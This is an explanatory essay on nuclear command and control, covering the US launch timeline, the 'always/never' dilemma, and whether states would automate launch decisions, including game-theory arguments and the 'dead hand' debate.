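# Will states automate nuclear launch decisions, and can restraint hold without a treaty?

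## How a nuclear launch is ordered and what it would mean to automate it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs a way to detect an attack, put a decision before its leader and send a launch order to the crews who hold the weapons. Specialists call this combination of sensors, people, procedures and links nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's briefing paper *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

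Computers already do much of the work in nuclear command systems, but as far as outside researchers can tell, none of the nine nuclear-armed states lets a computer decide to fire. Automated launch means a system that, once someone has switched it on, can order a nuclear launch with no further human decision.

### One decision, minute by minute

Outsiders know more about the American launch procedure than about any other country's. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, reconstructed how it would run if Russia fired long-range missiles at the United States. His timetable is one specialist's work, not an official schedule.

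About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust and sends the data to several command centres. Warning teams there have until minute four to report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president between minutes four and nine and add whichever senior advisers they can reach to the call. The head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, then has about a minute to describe the threat, explain the response options and their likely casualties, and recommend a response.

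Ground radars detect the missiles only in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen. The Congressional Research Service describes the American warning system as using two independent kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, which makes it less likely that a fault in one will be mistaken for an attack. On Blair's timetable, the president is briefed before the radars have detected anything.

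The president has until about minute 17 to decide, which allows seven minutes at most. An earlier article, Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), gave tighter figures for some high-threat situations, with a thirty-second briefing and six minutes or less to decide. In a separate paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service notes that the president needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Advisers on the line may give their views if the president asks for them. Blair reports that in exercises and real alerts, sometimes no advisers joined in time, and only the president and the head of Strategic Command were on the call.

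To give the order, the president picks an option, usually from the prepared war plans that a military aide carries in a briefcase called the "football", and tells the Pentagon's command centre. Officers there take about half a minute to verify the president's identity, using a code from a card called the "biscuit". They then turn the choice into a message about 150 characters long, according to Lewis and Tertrais (2019) in *The Finger on the Button*. The message contains the war plan, the launch time, and codes to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. It has gone directly to the crews by minute 20.

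The crews check the message against sealed codes in their safes. To fire land-based missiles, four officers in two separate underground capsules normally have to turn their keys together. The first missiles leave their silos at minute 22 and the last at minute 27, just as Russian warheads begin to land. Submarines start firing at about minute 35. Bombers need eight to twelve hours to reach their firing points, and their crews can still turn back. Missiles cannot be recalled, and Hays (2026) points out in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that land-based missiles cannot be disabled in flight.

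The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation, estimates that the American launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, while Blair allows about fifteen for submarines. If incoming missiles take thirty minutes to arrive, the Initiative's figures leave between 18 and 28 minutes for everything from the first satellite signal to the president's order. Missiles from a submarine close to the American coast would arrive in about fifteen minutes, before the president would give the order on Blair's timetable. Many nuclear decisions would be less rushed. A leader considering using nuclear weapons first, or answering a limited strike, may have days or weeks, as Shanahan (2025) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

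It is hard to say how far the American picture holds elsewhere. Lewis and Tertrais compared all nine nuclear-armed states as of 2019 and found large gaps in the public record. Russia's president holds the authority to launch, but the defence minister and probably the chief of the General Staff also have nuclear briefcases, and it is unclear whether a launch needs their consent. The French president decides alone, and a senior general then apparently enters a second code. Britain's prime minister holds the authority to launch, though the tradition of cabinet government favours consulting ministers. India and Pakistan both describe collective bodies under a prime minister. China assigns the decision to its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and outsiders know of no procedure for replacing a leader who dies in an attack. Little is known about Israel and North Korea beyond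 who would probably decide. Every state except North Korea claims to require at least two people to act together at certain points in the chain of command.

### Always and never

Each of these procedures has to ensure that a nuclear weapon always fires when a legitimate authority orders it and never fires otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. Military writers often call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

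It is a dilemma because safeguards for one half tend to weaken the other. An electronic lock that stops a thief from using a warhead also stops a loyal crew if the code never reaches them. A rule that two officers must act together prevents an unstable one from firing alone, but it also prevents a lawful launch if one of them is dead. Conversely, a leader who authorises commanders to fire on their own judgement makes retaliation more certain but increases the number of people who could start a war by mistake. A faster procedure is more likely to get the order out before enemy warheads arrive, but less likely to expose a false alarm.

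States have settled the matter differently. Hays notes that American designers built the locks on warheads partly to slow the last stage down and leave room for human oversight. British submarines carry no comparable locks, which the Ministry of Defence considers irrelevant because so many people must act together. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) adds that a state with a strong preference for "always" may accept a greater risk of unauthorised use, and in the extreme case may build a system that fires after its leaders are dead.

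Launch procedures separate the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry it out. A president can order a launch but cannot physically fire the weapons. That takes crews acting together, who have no authority to launch on their own. A fully automated system would have both the authority and the ability to launch.

### Why the time is so short

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Lewis calls much the same option "launch under attack", a term Hays reserves for waiting until the first warheads explode. The option matters most for missiles in silos, whose positions an enemy knows and can target. To be sure of using them, a state has to launch before the attacking warheads arrive. The leader therefore has only the enemy missiles' flight time to decide, minus the minutes needed for detection, briefing and transmitting the order.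 The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions or only once the attack was over. Blair argues that in practice the procedure pushes a president towards the earliest choice, a pressure known as "jamming". The Congressional Research Service reports that other analysts disagree, saying a president can always wait and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

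Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. When it is secure, a state is under less pressure to launch quickly. Missile submarines hidden at sea do not have to fire within half an hour, and Blair thinks the American ones could wait months for direction. But if a state doubts that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, the pressure returns, because it may lose any weapons it does not fire at once.

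Surviving weapons are of little use, however, if nobody is left to order their launch. Decapitation is an attack that kills the leaders or cuts the links they need to order retaliation. Leaders must act before they are killed or cut off, and they may have less warning than for an attack on distant silos. Hays speaks of only minutes for some submarine-launched and hypersonic missiles. States prepare for this with lines of succession and airborne command posts. Some have used pre-delegation, which authorizes subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. Another option is a system that sends the launch order automatically when leaders can no longer communicate. The Soviet Perimetr system came close to this, though it kept duty officers in the decision.

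### What a machine could take over

Automation can enter at any point in the chain, and it has gone much further at some points than at others. Set against Blair's timetable for the United States, the machine's share looks roughly like this:

| Step | Minutes after enemy launch | Today | Further automation would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 (satellites), 10–15 (radars) | Largely automatic | AI that merges data from more sensors |
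| Assessment | 4 onward | Computers predict impact areas; human teams state their confidence | Software that issues the confidence rating |
| Options | 9–10 | Planners prepare options; a commander briefs the president | Software that ranks targets or recommends a response |
| **Decision** | **10–17** | **The president alone** | **Automated launch** |
| Authentication and transmission | 17–22 | Networks carry the message; people verify the codes | Software that verifies and relays the order without crews |
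| Firing and flight | 22 onward | Crews turn keys; missiles follow a set course | Weapons that find their own targets after release |

Detection has relied on machines from the start, since people could not filter cluttered radar returns unaided. Assessment is coming to rely on them too. The US Missile Defense Agency, for example, has tried AI algorithms that pick out missile trajectories against a cluttered background. Decision support is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information and options for the humans who decide. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, gives an example in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* of a program that might advise the president, in the confusion of a nuclear war, that other strikes have already destroyed a given target. Vaddi also describes automation at the far end of the chain, though no American nuclear weapon works that way now. A president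 would approve a general option, and autonomous weapons would then carry it out without separate approval for each strike.

Accounts differ somewhat on how far AI has already entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In March 2025, the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". That September, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two statements may be compatible, depending on what counts as "directly".

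Automated launch means automating the decision to launch. If a computer only warns, advises or relays orders, a person still makes that decision, even if the computer strongly influences it. Launch can be automated without AI, using a simple rule that sends the order if sensors detect nuclear explosions on home soil and the capital does not respond. Whoever switches on such a system makes a kind of decision, but makes it in advance, without knowing the circumstances of any launch.

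### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from a 2012 Pentagon policy on weapons in general, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human on the loop can stop what the machine has begun, but the machine can begin without that person's approval. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one is in a position to intervene. For a nuclear launch, having a human in the loop means that nothing fires unless a person decides to fire it. An on-the-loop system might start a countdown and launch unless an officer cancelled it, so it would still launch if the officer were dead or cut off.

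The phrase does not specify which human must be involved, or at which step. If a missile crew turned its keys on an order composed by a computer, people would be in the chain, but the computer would have determined that war had begun. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a definition that would settle such cases.

States can also commit themselves to human control more or less firmly. A national policy is a rule that a government sets for itself and can usually change. In a political declaration, one or more states tell others what they intend to do, without legal force. The American and Chinese presidents made one on this subject in 2024, which Vaddi would not call an agreement. A norm is a shared expectation about what states should not do, and it may exist without any legal obligation. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law and may give them a right to inspect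 one another.

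## The case that states will keep humans in command out of self-interest

Arms control usually works as a bargain in which each side gives up something it would rather keep, on condition that the other does the same, and each wants a way to detect cheating. Automated launch seems a poor subject for such a bargain, because an inspector would have to examine software. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that outsiders can count missile silos and see submarines when they come into port, but the rule about who may order a launch is in a country's code and operating procedures. No nuclear-armed state will show those to foreigners, because anything that let a rival check the system could also help the rival attack it.

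Scharre thinks that if American officials keep humans in charge of nuclear launch because they consider the alternative unwise, they do not need proof that other countries are doing the same. In Scharre's words, "we're going to do it anyways", and another country's decision to automate would not make automation a good idea. Scharre compares this to biological weapons, which the United States has renounced and would not want back even if other countries kept small covert programmes, because the risk of harm to the country that owns them is too high.

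This is an argument for unilateral restraint, in which a state forgoes a practice whether or not others do. A government must worry about cheating when it gives up something valuable, but if it does not want what it is giving up, its diplomats can ask other states for the same promise and accept it without inspection, because its own promise leaves it no worse off if they break theirs. Scharre would still like all five permanent members of the UN Security Council to commit to human control, and would welcome "credible assurances" that they mean it, but American policy does not depend on getting either.

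### Why a state would not want the system

Leaders seldom give away their largest powers, and the power to start a nuclear war is the largest they have. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), rests mainly on this point. It argues that elected leaders would not let a computer choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike, and that proposing such a thing in public would probably end their careers. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to hand over big decisions. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", as the commentary describes it, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

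The procurement evidence is weaker than it looks, because a military that wanted automated launch software would be unlikely to advertise for it. A search of published requests would probably find nothing whether or not any military wanted such software. The argument that leaders will keep humans in command to protect their own power also fails for a system that fires only once the leadership is dead, since a leader who sets one up gives up no power while alive.

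Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, gave ChinaTalk a stronger version of this argument. He said that using a nuclear weapon is a political decision, in which a president weighs the military analysis along with how another country's people will react and what will happen at home. If analysis were enough, he said, governments could have fed the war plan into a computer long ago, without AI. If no state relies on automated launch today, it is by choice rather than for lack of technology, which is some evidence that states will keep making that choice when better machines arrive.

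The second reason for restraint is that a state would suffer the consequences of its own system's mistakes. A mistaken launch against a nuclear-armed rival would bring retaliation, probably within the hour, and sooner if the rival launches on warning. Early-warning systems have produced false alarms before, and hackers might try to cause one. The state also could not find out in advance how often the system would fail. Scharre contrasts it with a self-driving car, which engineers can test on real roads and judge by its accidents. There has never been a surprise nuclear attack between nuclear-armed states, so engineers would have no reliable data to train the system on and no real attack to test it against.

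Speed offers little benefit to a state whose forces would survive an attack, so it is unlikely to justify these drawbacks. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) predicted for this reason in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that states confident in their second-strike capability, such as the United States, would prefer to keep their existing command systems. Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on US-Russian nuclear arms control, made a similar case for the United States to ChinaTalk. He said that leaving the first decision to the president means "a very stressful few minutes", but that the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders, and that taking the human out "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit".

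Speed is also less valuable against most nuclear targets. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, and drones hunted for hidden launchers that might fire and move at any moment. Software that sorts and matches targets quickly is very useful in that kind of fighting. Nuclear weapons, as AI Frontiers notes, are mostly for large targets that planners chose long before. Some nuclear targets do move, especially mobile missile launchers, but software can help find them faster without having the authority to launch a nuclear strike.

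### Who agrees

People who disagree about much else in nuclear policy agree on this. Shanahan, the retired general, who is among the cautious, thinks the dangers of speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement in them probably outweigh the benefits. He would go further and limit how AI shapes the information that leaders receive.

Robert Peters runs the national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he openly discusses how the United States might use nuclear weapons against China to gain a military objective or end a war on good terms. He wants the Pentagon to build AI models of Chinese leaders to estimate their reactions. In one hypothetical case, American conventional weapons destroy a naval base on Hainan island, and the model estimates a 10 percent chance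 of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. A commander would weigh these estimates alongside other information. Yet Peters holds that responsible nuclear powers "cannot cede to a computer" the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Writers who are relatively hopeful about AI in nuclear forces mostly stop short of supporting automated launch decisions. Scharre and Michael Depp's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient, provided that its designers allowed for the limits of both humans and machines. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) reviewed the academic debate and found very few scholars who favour automating nuclear use. The best-known exceptions, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United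 States might need an automated response system because new weapons leave so little time to react.

This agreement suggests that restraint does not depend on which party or school of thought is in power in Washington. McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he proposed in 2021 that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do that. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence and office work. But nearly all the people who agree on this are American, and the United States has survivable submarines, a professional officer corps and strong conventional forces. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about the United States but much weaker evidence about Pakistan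 or North Korea.

### The comparison in numbers

The self-interest argument depends on whether automated launch raises the risk of accidental war by more than it lowers the risk of being attacked. Nobody knows the real figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose automation makes retaliation more certain, which deters enemies slightly and cuts a state's yearly chance of suffering a nuclear attack by 0.02 percentage points. Suppose it also raises the yearly chance of an accidental launch by 0.05 percentage points, and that any accidental launch leads to nuclear war. The state's yearly risk of nuclear war then rises by 0.03 percentage points, which adds up to about 1.5 percentage points over fifty years.

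In general, automation pays only if

*cut in the chance of attack × harm from an attack > added chance of an accident × harm from an accident*

If the two harms are equal, only the probabilities matter, and 0.02 is less than 0.05. But a surprise attack may destroy much of a state's arsenal in the first hour, which is probably worse for the state than a war in which it launched first. Even so, with these figures, the state would have to consider the surprise attack more than two and a half times as bad for automation to be worthwhile, and that is hard to believe when either war could destroy most of its cities.

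The benefit of automation is also limited, unlike the added risk of accidents, because a system cannot deter more attacks than would otherwise have come. If the yearly chance of a deliberate attack were only 0.04 percent without the system, deterring every attack would not make up for a 0.05-point increase in the yearly chance of an accident. Leaving a system switched on is therefore least attractive in quiet times, when the chance of attack is lowest. The Soviet Perimetr system was reportedly meant to be activated only in a crisis, which fits this reasoning, although a false alarm would also be most dangerous then.

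An automated launch system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and thinks it works, but the risk of accidents exists either way. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state would struggle to demonstrate such a system, because the automation is in software. They compare the state to a driver in a game of chicken, where two cars race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver has torn out the steering wheel but cannot show the other driver. This makes the car harder to control without giving the opponent a new reason to swerve.

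Bluffing is safer than automating. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, observe that if automation brings advantages, a state may be tempted to claim falsely that it has such a system. A successful bluff would bring the whole 0.02-point benefit without the accidents. A leader caught lying would find it harder to make later threats credible. Still, a state that wants its enemies to fear an automated launch has some reason to announce a system and not turn it on.

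### If a rival automates

If a rival automates, accidents in its system raise the first state's yearly risk of nuclear war by 0.05 percentage points. The first state cannot undo this by automating too. Its own system would still cut the chance of attack by 0.02 points and add 0.05 points of accident risk, so its total risk would rise further.

The middle column below gives the added yearly risk for "our" state in each case. The last column ranks the outcomes for the same state in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model for situations where mutual restraint is hard to sustain.

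| Our state | Its rival | Automated nuclear launch: added yearly risk of nuclear war (percentage points) | Prisoner's dilemma: rank of outcome for our state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps humans in command | Keeps humans in command | 0 | Second best |
| Automates | Keeps humans in command | +0.03 | Best |
| Keeps humans in command | Automates | +0.05 | Worst |
| Automates | Automates | +0.08 | Third best |

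In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent. The last column has the same pattern. Our state does better by automating whether the rival holds back (best instead of second best) or automates (third best instead of worst). The rival reasons the same way, so both automate and finish third best, though mutual restraint would have given each of them the second-best outcome. To escape this, they need a way to detect or punish cheating, which is why verification matters so much in ordinary arms control.

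With nuclear launch, by contrast, the incentives favor restraint. Automating makes our state worse off by 0.03 points whether or not the rival keeps humans in command. Neither side gains by automating, so a treaty would have no such incentive to counter. If both sides see this, they will keep humans in command, which is the best outcome for both.

A state should still care what its rivals do. In the table, our state's risk falls by 0.05 points if it can persuade the rival to keep humans in command, which is more than it could gain by any change in its own system. McGuire told ChinaTalk, about autonomous weapons in general, that if other countries use systems prone to accidents, "that's very bad for us". So even a government that would keep humans in command whatever its rivals did has a strong motive to spread the norm, explain its reasons, and perhaps share what it knows about safety.

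The comparison would change, however, if a rival's automation made a successful surprise attack more likely. A system that fires only in retaliation would not do this, because it makes the rival more dangerous to attack but no better at attacking. Suppose instead that the rival automated its search for our state's submarines and mobile missiles, and linked that search to weapons that could strike before anyone could order a response. Our state might then expect automation to cut its chance of being attacked by 0.08 points instead of 0.02. Because 0.08 exceeds 0.05, automation would be in its interest. On this reasoning, a government should be alarmed by a rival's growing ability to disarm it, whether or not that ability involves AI.

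A rival's automation strengthens the case for restraint in one respect. A human opponent who sees a single missile coming may suspect a mistake and wait, but an automated system might fire back at once. The more others automate, the less likely anyone is to catch an accident before it becomes a war.

### Why conventional weapons may be different

The prisoner's dilemma may describe conventional autonomous weapons much better. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre recalled Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. In a fight between drone swarms or between missiles and air defences, the side that waits for human approval may lose. Each military would then want to automate whatever the other did, and both could end up in a war that neither can follow or stop. Scharre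 compares this with high-frequency trading, where competing algorithms have caused sudden crashes within minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too sharply, but nobody has a similar way to halt a war.

Mistakes with conventional weapons also do less damage, which matters as much as the speed. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air defence system trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar and shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues cite this as an example of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. People died, and the army changed its training, but it kept the Patriot and the war continued. A military can absorb errors of that size and may still benefit overall if the faster system wins more battles, but it cannot absorb a mistaken nuclear launch.

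Even in conventional war, the case for automation has limits. Scharre notes that militaries often learn what works only in battle, and that commanders have good reason to distrust a weapon untested in combat. Speed also matters more in some kinds of warfare than in others. Scharre expects humans to lose control soonest in cyberspace, where attacks can unfold in seconds, while a ground invasion would still take at least days.

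American policy roughly follows this division. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the United States has opposed bans on "killer robots" because it expects more automation to bring military dominance, and that the Pentagon is reluctant to set firm limits on automating anything except the decision to use nuclear weapons. Self-interest explains both positions, since the government resists limits where it thinks automation would help it and has accepted one where it thinks automation would hurt it. This is encouraging for nuclear restraint as long as those interests don't change.

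### When the argument fails

Self-interest can also favor automation, in at least four situations. The most obvious is when a state doubts its forces would survive an attack, because it then gains more from a faster response while the risk of accidents stays the same. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues expected such states to accept more risk from automation. They also reported that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, the reverse of the American priority. China has since enlarged its arsenal considerably.

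AI might make more states feel exposed. Shanahan warns that reliable tracking of submarines and mobile launchers could undermine a country's confidence that it can retaliate. The two former officials on ChinaTalk disagreed about how soon this could happen. McGuire would not count on hiding something as large as a missile submarine even in the next five to ten years, while Vaddi did not think such detection was close. Scharre considers a disarming strike "super unlikely", because the attacker would have to find nearly every weapon at once and shoot down any it missed. But Scharre adds that the defender, who decides whether to automate, may feel vulnerable anyway.

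A frightened state can make retaliation more certain and still leave the decision to people, by building more submarines or mobile missiles or by using pre-delegation. Automation has to be better than these options as well as the existing arrangements. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces for this reason. But a poor state may not be able to afford them, and a state whose enemy is moving quickly may not be able to build them in time.

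Leaders may also see risks in human command. A dictator may fear that a general will ignore a launch order or use the weapons in a coup. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a regime might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. McGuire gave ChinaTalk a similar explanation of Russia's system, attributing it to distrust of the people who would have to carry out the order rather than to a belief that automation gave Russia a strategic advantage.

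This can be consistent with the claim that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to hand decisions to a machine, because the two claims concern different steps. A dictator can automate everything below the top, so that no officer can refuse, and still make the launch decision himself. That is not automated launch, though it removes many of the people who might have stopped a mistaken order. It becomes automated launch if he also wants the weapons to fire after his death and trusts no successor to give the order, as a jealous and suspicious ruler might well do.

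A third exception arises in a losing war. A leader who expects defeat to bring his overthrow or death has little left to lose, so he may accept a risk that would be mad for the country as a whole. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". Schwartz and Horowitz think such a leader might automate a nuclear threat to make it more believable and force the enemy to back down. The comparison of attacks and accidents leaves out this aim of winning a concession. The situation is closer to the game of chicken than to either pattern in the table. In chicken, a driver who sees that the other cannot steer does best to swerve. The victim of such a threat would likewise have a reason to give way, but not to copy it, so the temptation is to automate first.

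Finally, a government might come to believe that a machine is safer than people. The example assumed that automation adds accidents. If officials thought it would prevent more mistaken launches than it caused, even a secure state with loyal officers would have a reason to automate. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, raised this possibility by analogy with driverless taxis, which he would now choose over an ordinary human driver every time. Vaddi replied that a decision to use nuclear weapons is political and has to draw on a president's own experience and feelings. That reply may persuade people who want a human to be responsible for the choice whatever its quality, but it will not persuade those who only want fewer mistakes.

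Some opponents of automated launch already use similar reasoning. Peters writes that if AI models predict an enemy's reactions better than humans can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". Peters means using them only for advice and rules out anything more. But a government that had relied on such advice through several crises might find it harder to explain why AI shouldn't also make the launch decision. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that the risks countries accept in this field depend on both technical progress and their beliefs about it.

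People can lose trust in machines too quickly. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes, and often preferred the human even when the algorithm had done better. One public failure might therefore put governments off automation for years. However, a launch system could run for decades without facing a real attack, and its owner might take those years as proof that it worked.

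## The case that some states will be tempted to automate

Strategists have given two main reasons why a government might want a machine to launch its nuclear weapons. The first is that a machine could retaliate after an attack that came too fast for any leader to answer. Two Americans have persistently argued this. The second is that a machine could make an enemy believe a threat that no sane leader would carry out. This argument comes from Cold War theory and has recently gained some experimental support.

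### An American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin started from a problem they called "attack-time compression". In the 1950s, Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and Lowther and McGiffin expected newer weapons to cut it further. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them, which might leave the president no chance to decide on a response.

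They described four options. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by moving missiles from silos onto roads and railways, but many Americans and perhaps the country's leaders would die before it retaliated. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, a policy they called "antithetical to American values". It could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they too would have only minutes to respond and would prefer to negotiate. Or it could build an AI-based command system that would detect an attack, select the appropriate response from those the president had chosen in advance, and send the order.

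The article drew mostly hostile replies. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had misrepresented the argument, since AI was only one of the four options. He said they expected perfection from software but not from people, who make mistakes under stress and follow the group. He also warned that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technology its leaders swore they would never use.

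*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) left less room for that defence and described how the system would work. Soon after an election, in peacetime, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each, which staff would enter into the system. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster than today and show the president the earlier choice that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, find the closest match and authorise the response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

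Lowther and McGiffin say that this gives AI no decision-making authority, because the president has already decided. But the launch is still automated, since nobody makes a decision after the attack begins. The president's list also could not cover every case. A single missile, or a strike ordered by an enemy general against his government's wishes, might require a response that nobody had thought of in peacetime, and the software would still look for the closest match on the list.

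Their main safeguard requires several differently designed algorithms to agree before any data goes forward, and a human steps in if they disagree. This should catch many errors, but algorithms that read the same satellite feed can all be wrong at once. They are also most likely to disagree when an attack has damaged the sensors, and the people the system was meant to replace would then have to step in.

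In an interview in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), Lowther later described a narrower system, which would respond automatically "if the system lost contact with the president". That would remove fewer human decisions than the automatic mode of 2024, which could fire while the president was alive and on the phone. He wanted the choices made in advance because, he said, presidents no longer take part in nuclear war games and would be learning the subject with about five minutes to decide. That is a good argument for making presidents practise, which would not require automation.

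### Has warning time really shrunk?

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) thought the premise was wrong. Over a long flight, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more time, though its shifting path makes the target harder to predict. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach a command post in Nebraska. For decades, submarines off the American coast have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington. O'Brien believes Russia built these weapons to get past missile defences. Even if one of them killed the president, American missile submarines would still be at sea.

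O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with false or missing data. Before a war, an enemy would try to feed American sensors false data, and once fighting began it would attack the sensors and the links between them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, but in Go both players can see every stone. AI has become far more capable since 2019, as Lowther predicted, which weakens O'Brien's doubts about software in general. But even a better program would lack reliable data if an enemy cut or corrupted the feed. Its designers would have to decide how it should treat gaps in the data. If it ignored them, it might miss a real attack, but if it treated them as a sign of attack, a broken cable could start a war.

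There are cheaper ways to protect a president's ability to respond. O'Brien lists mobile command posts, backup communications, sealed letters for submarine commanders and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Few American specialists have sided with Lowther and McGiffin. At the 2025 *PONI Live Debate*, held by the Washington think tank CSIS, the defence consultant Sarah Mineiro argued for AI in nearly every part of nuclear command and admitted to exaggerating for the occasion. Even so, she ruled out automated release of nuclear weapons without a human on the loop.

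O'Brien's replies work because the United States is large, far from its enemies and well supplied with submarines. They don't help a state that has few weapons, none of them at sea, and enemy missiles only a few minutes away. Fear of losing their leaders led the Soviets to build the Perimeter system and probably led North Korea to pass its law providing for automatic retaliation. The argument for a dead hand therefore fits several other countries better than it fits the United States, which its advocates had in mind.

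### Why a ruinous threat is hard to believe

Threats to use nuclear weapons are hard to believe unless they are threats to retaliate for a nuclear attack. Suppose country A seizes some territory and warns that it will use nuclear weapons if country B comes to defend it. If B comes anyway, A has to choose between losing the territory and starting a war that would destroy both countries. Any sensible leader would rather lose the territory. B's leaders know this, so they ignore the warning. Charles de Gaulle doubted America's promise to protect Europe for the same reason, and asked whether it would really trade New York for Paris. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2017 study in which Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence, mainly because other nuclear threats are so hard to believe.

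In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) treated this as a problem of commitment. People who make such threats would not want to carry them out, but they do want to be bound to do so, because if the other side believes the threat, it will give way and nobody will get hurt. Schelling borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly gives up the ability to stop gets his way, because the other driver then has the last chance to prevent the crash.

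Governments have tried to give up control by making public threats that stake a leader's reputation, putting missiles on high alert, letting junior commanders fire on their own authority, and having leaders act as if they were mad. In each case, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, somebody still has to choose to launch, and that person may decide not to. The prospect of a senseless war will not stop a computer from launching unless someone has programmed it to take that into account.

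Schelling noticed that when a threat fails, there is often a moment before the punishment when both sides would like to find a way out. They can pretend that the line was somewhere else, or that nobody crossed it. A system that fires within minutes of detecting an aircraft leaves no time for this, which makes the threat easier to believe and far more dangerous. It is hard to remove the danger and keep the threat believable, because an enemy who knows that the leader can switch the system off can expect him to do so.

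### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of the idea in 1960, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, costing perhaps 10 billion dollars and buried thousands of feet underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Apart from the risk of coding errors, it looked like the perfect deterrent to a nuclear attack.

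Kahn added a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" to deter lesser offences. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union and give the machine's computer enough information about world affairs to detect any violation. If it detected one, the machine would end the world. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine.

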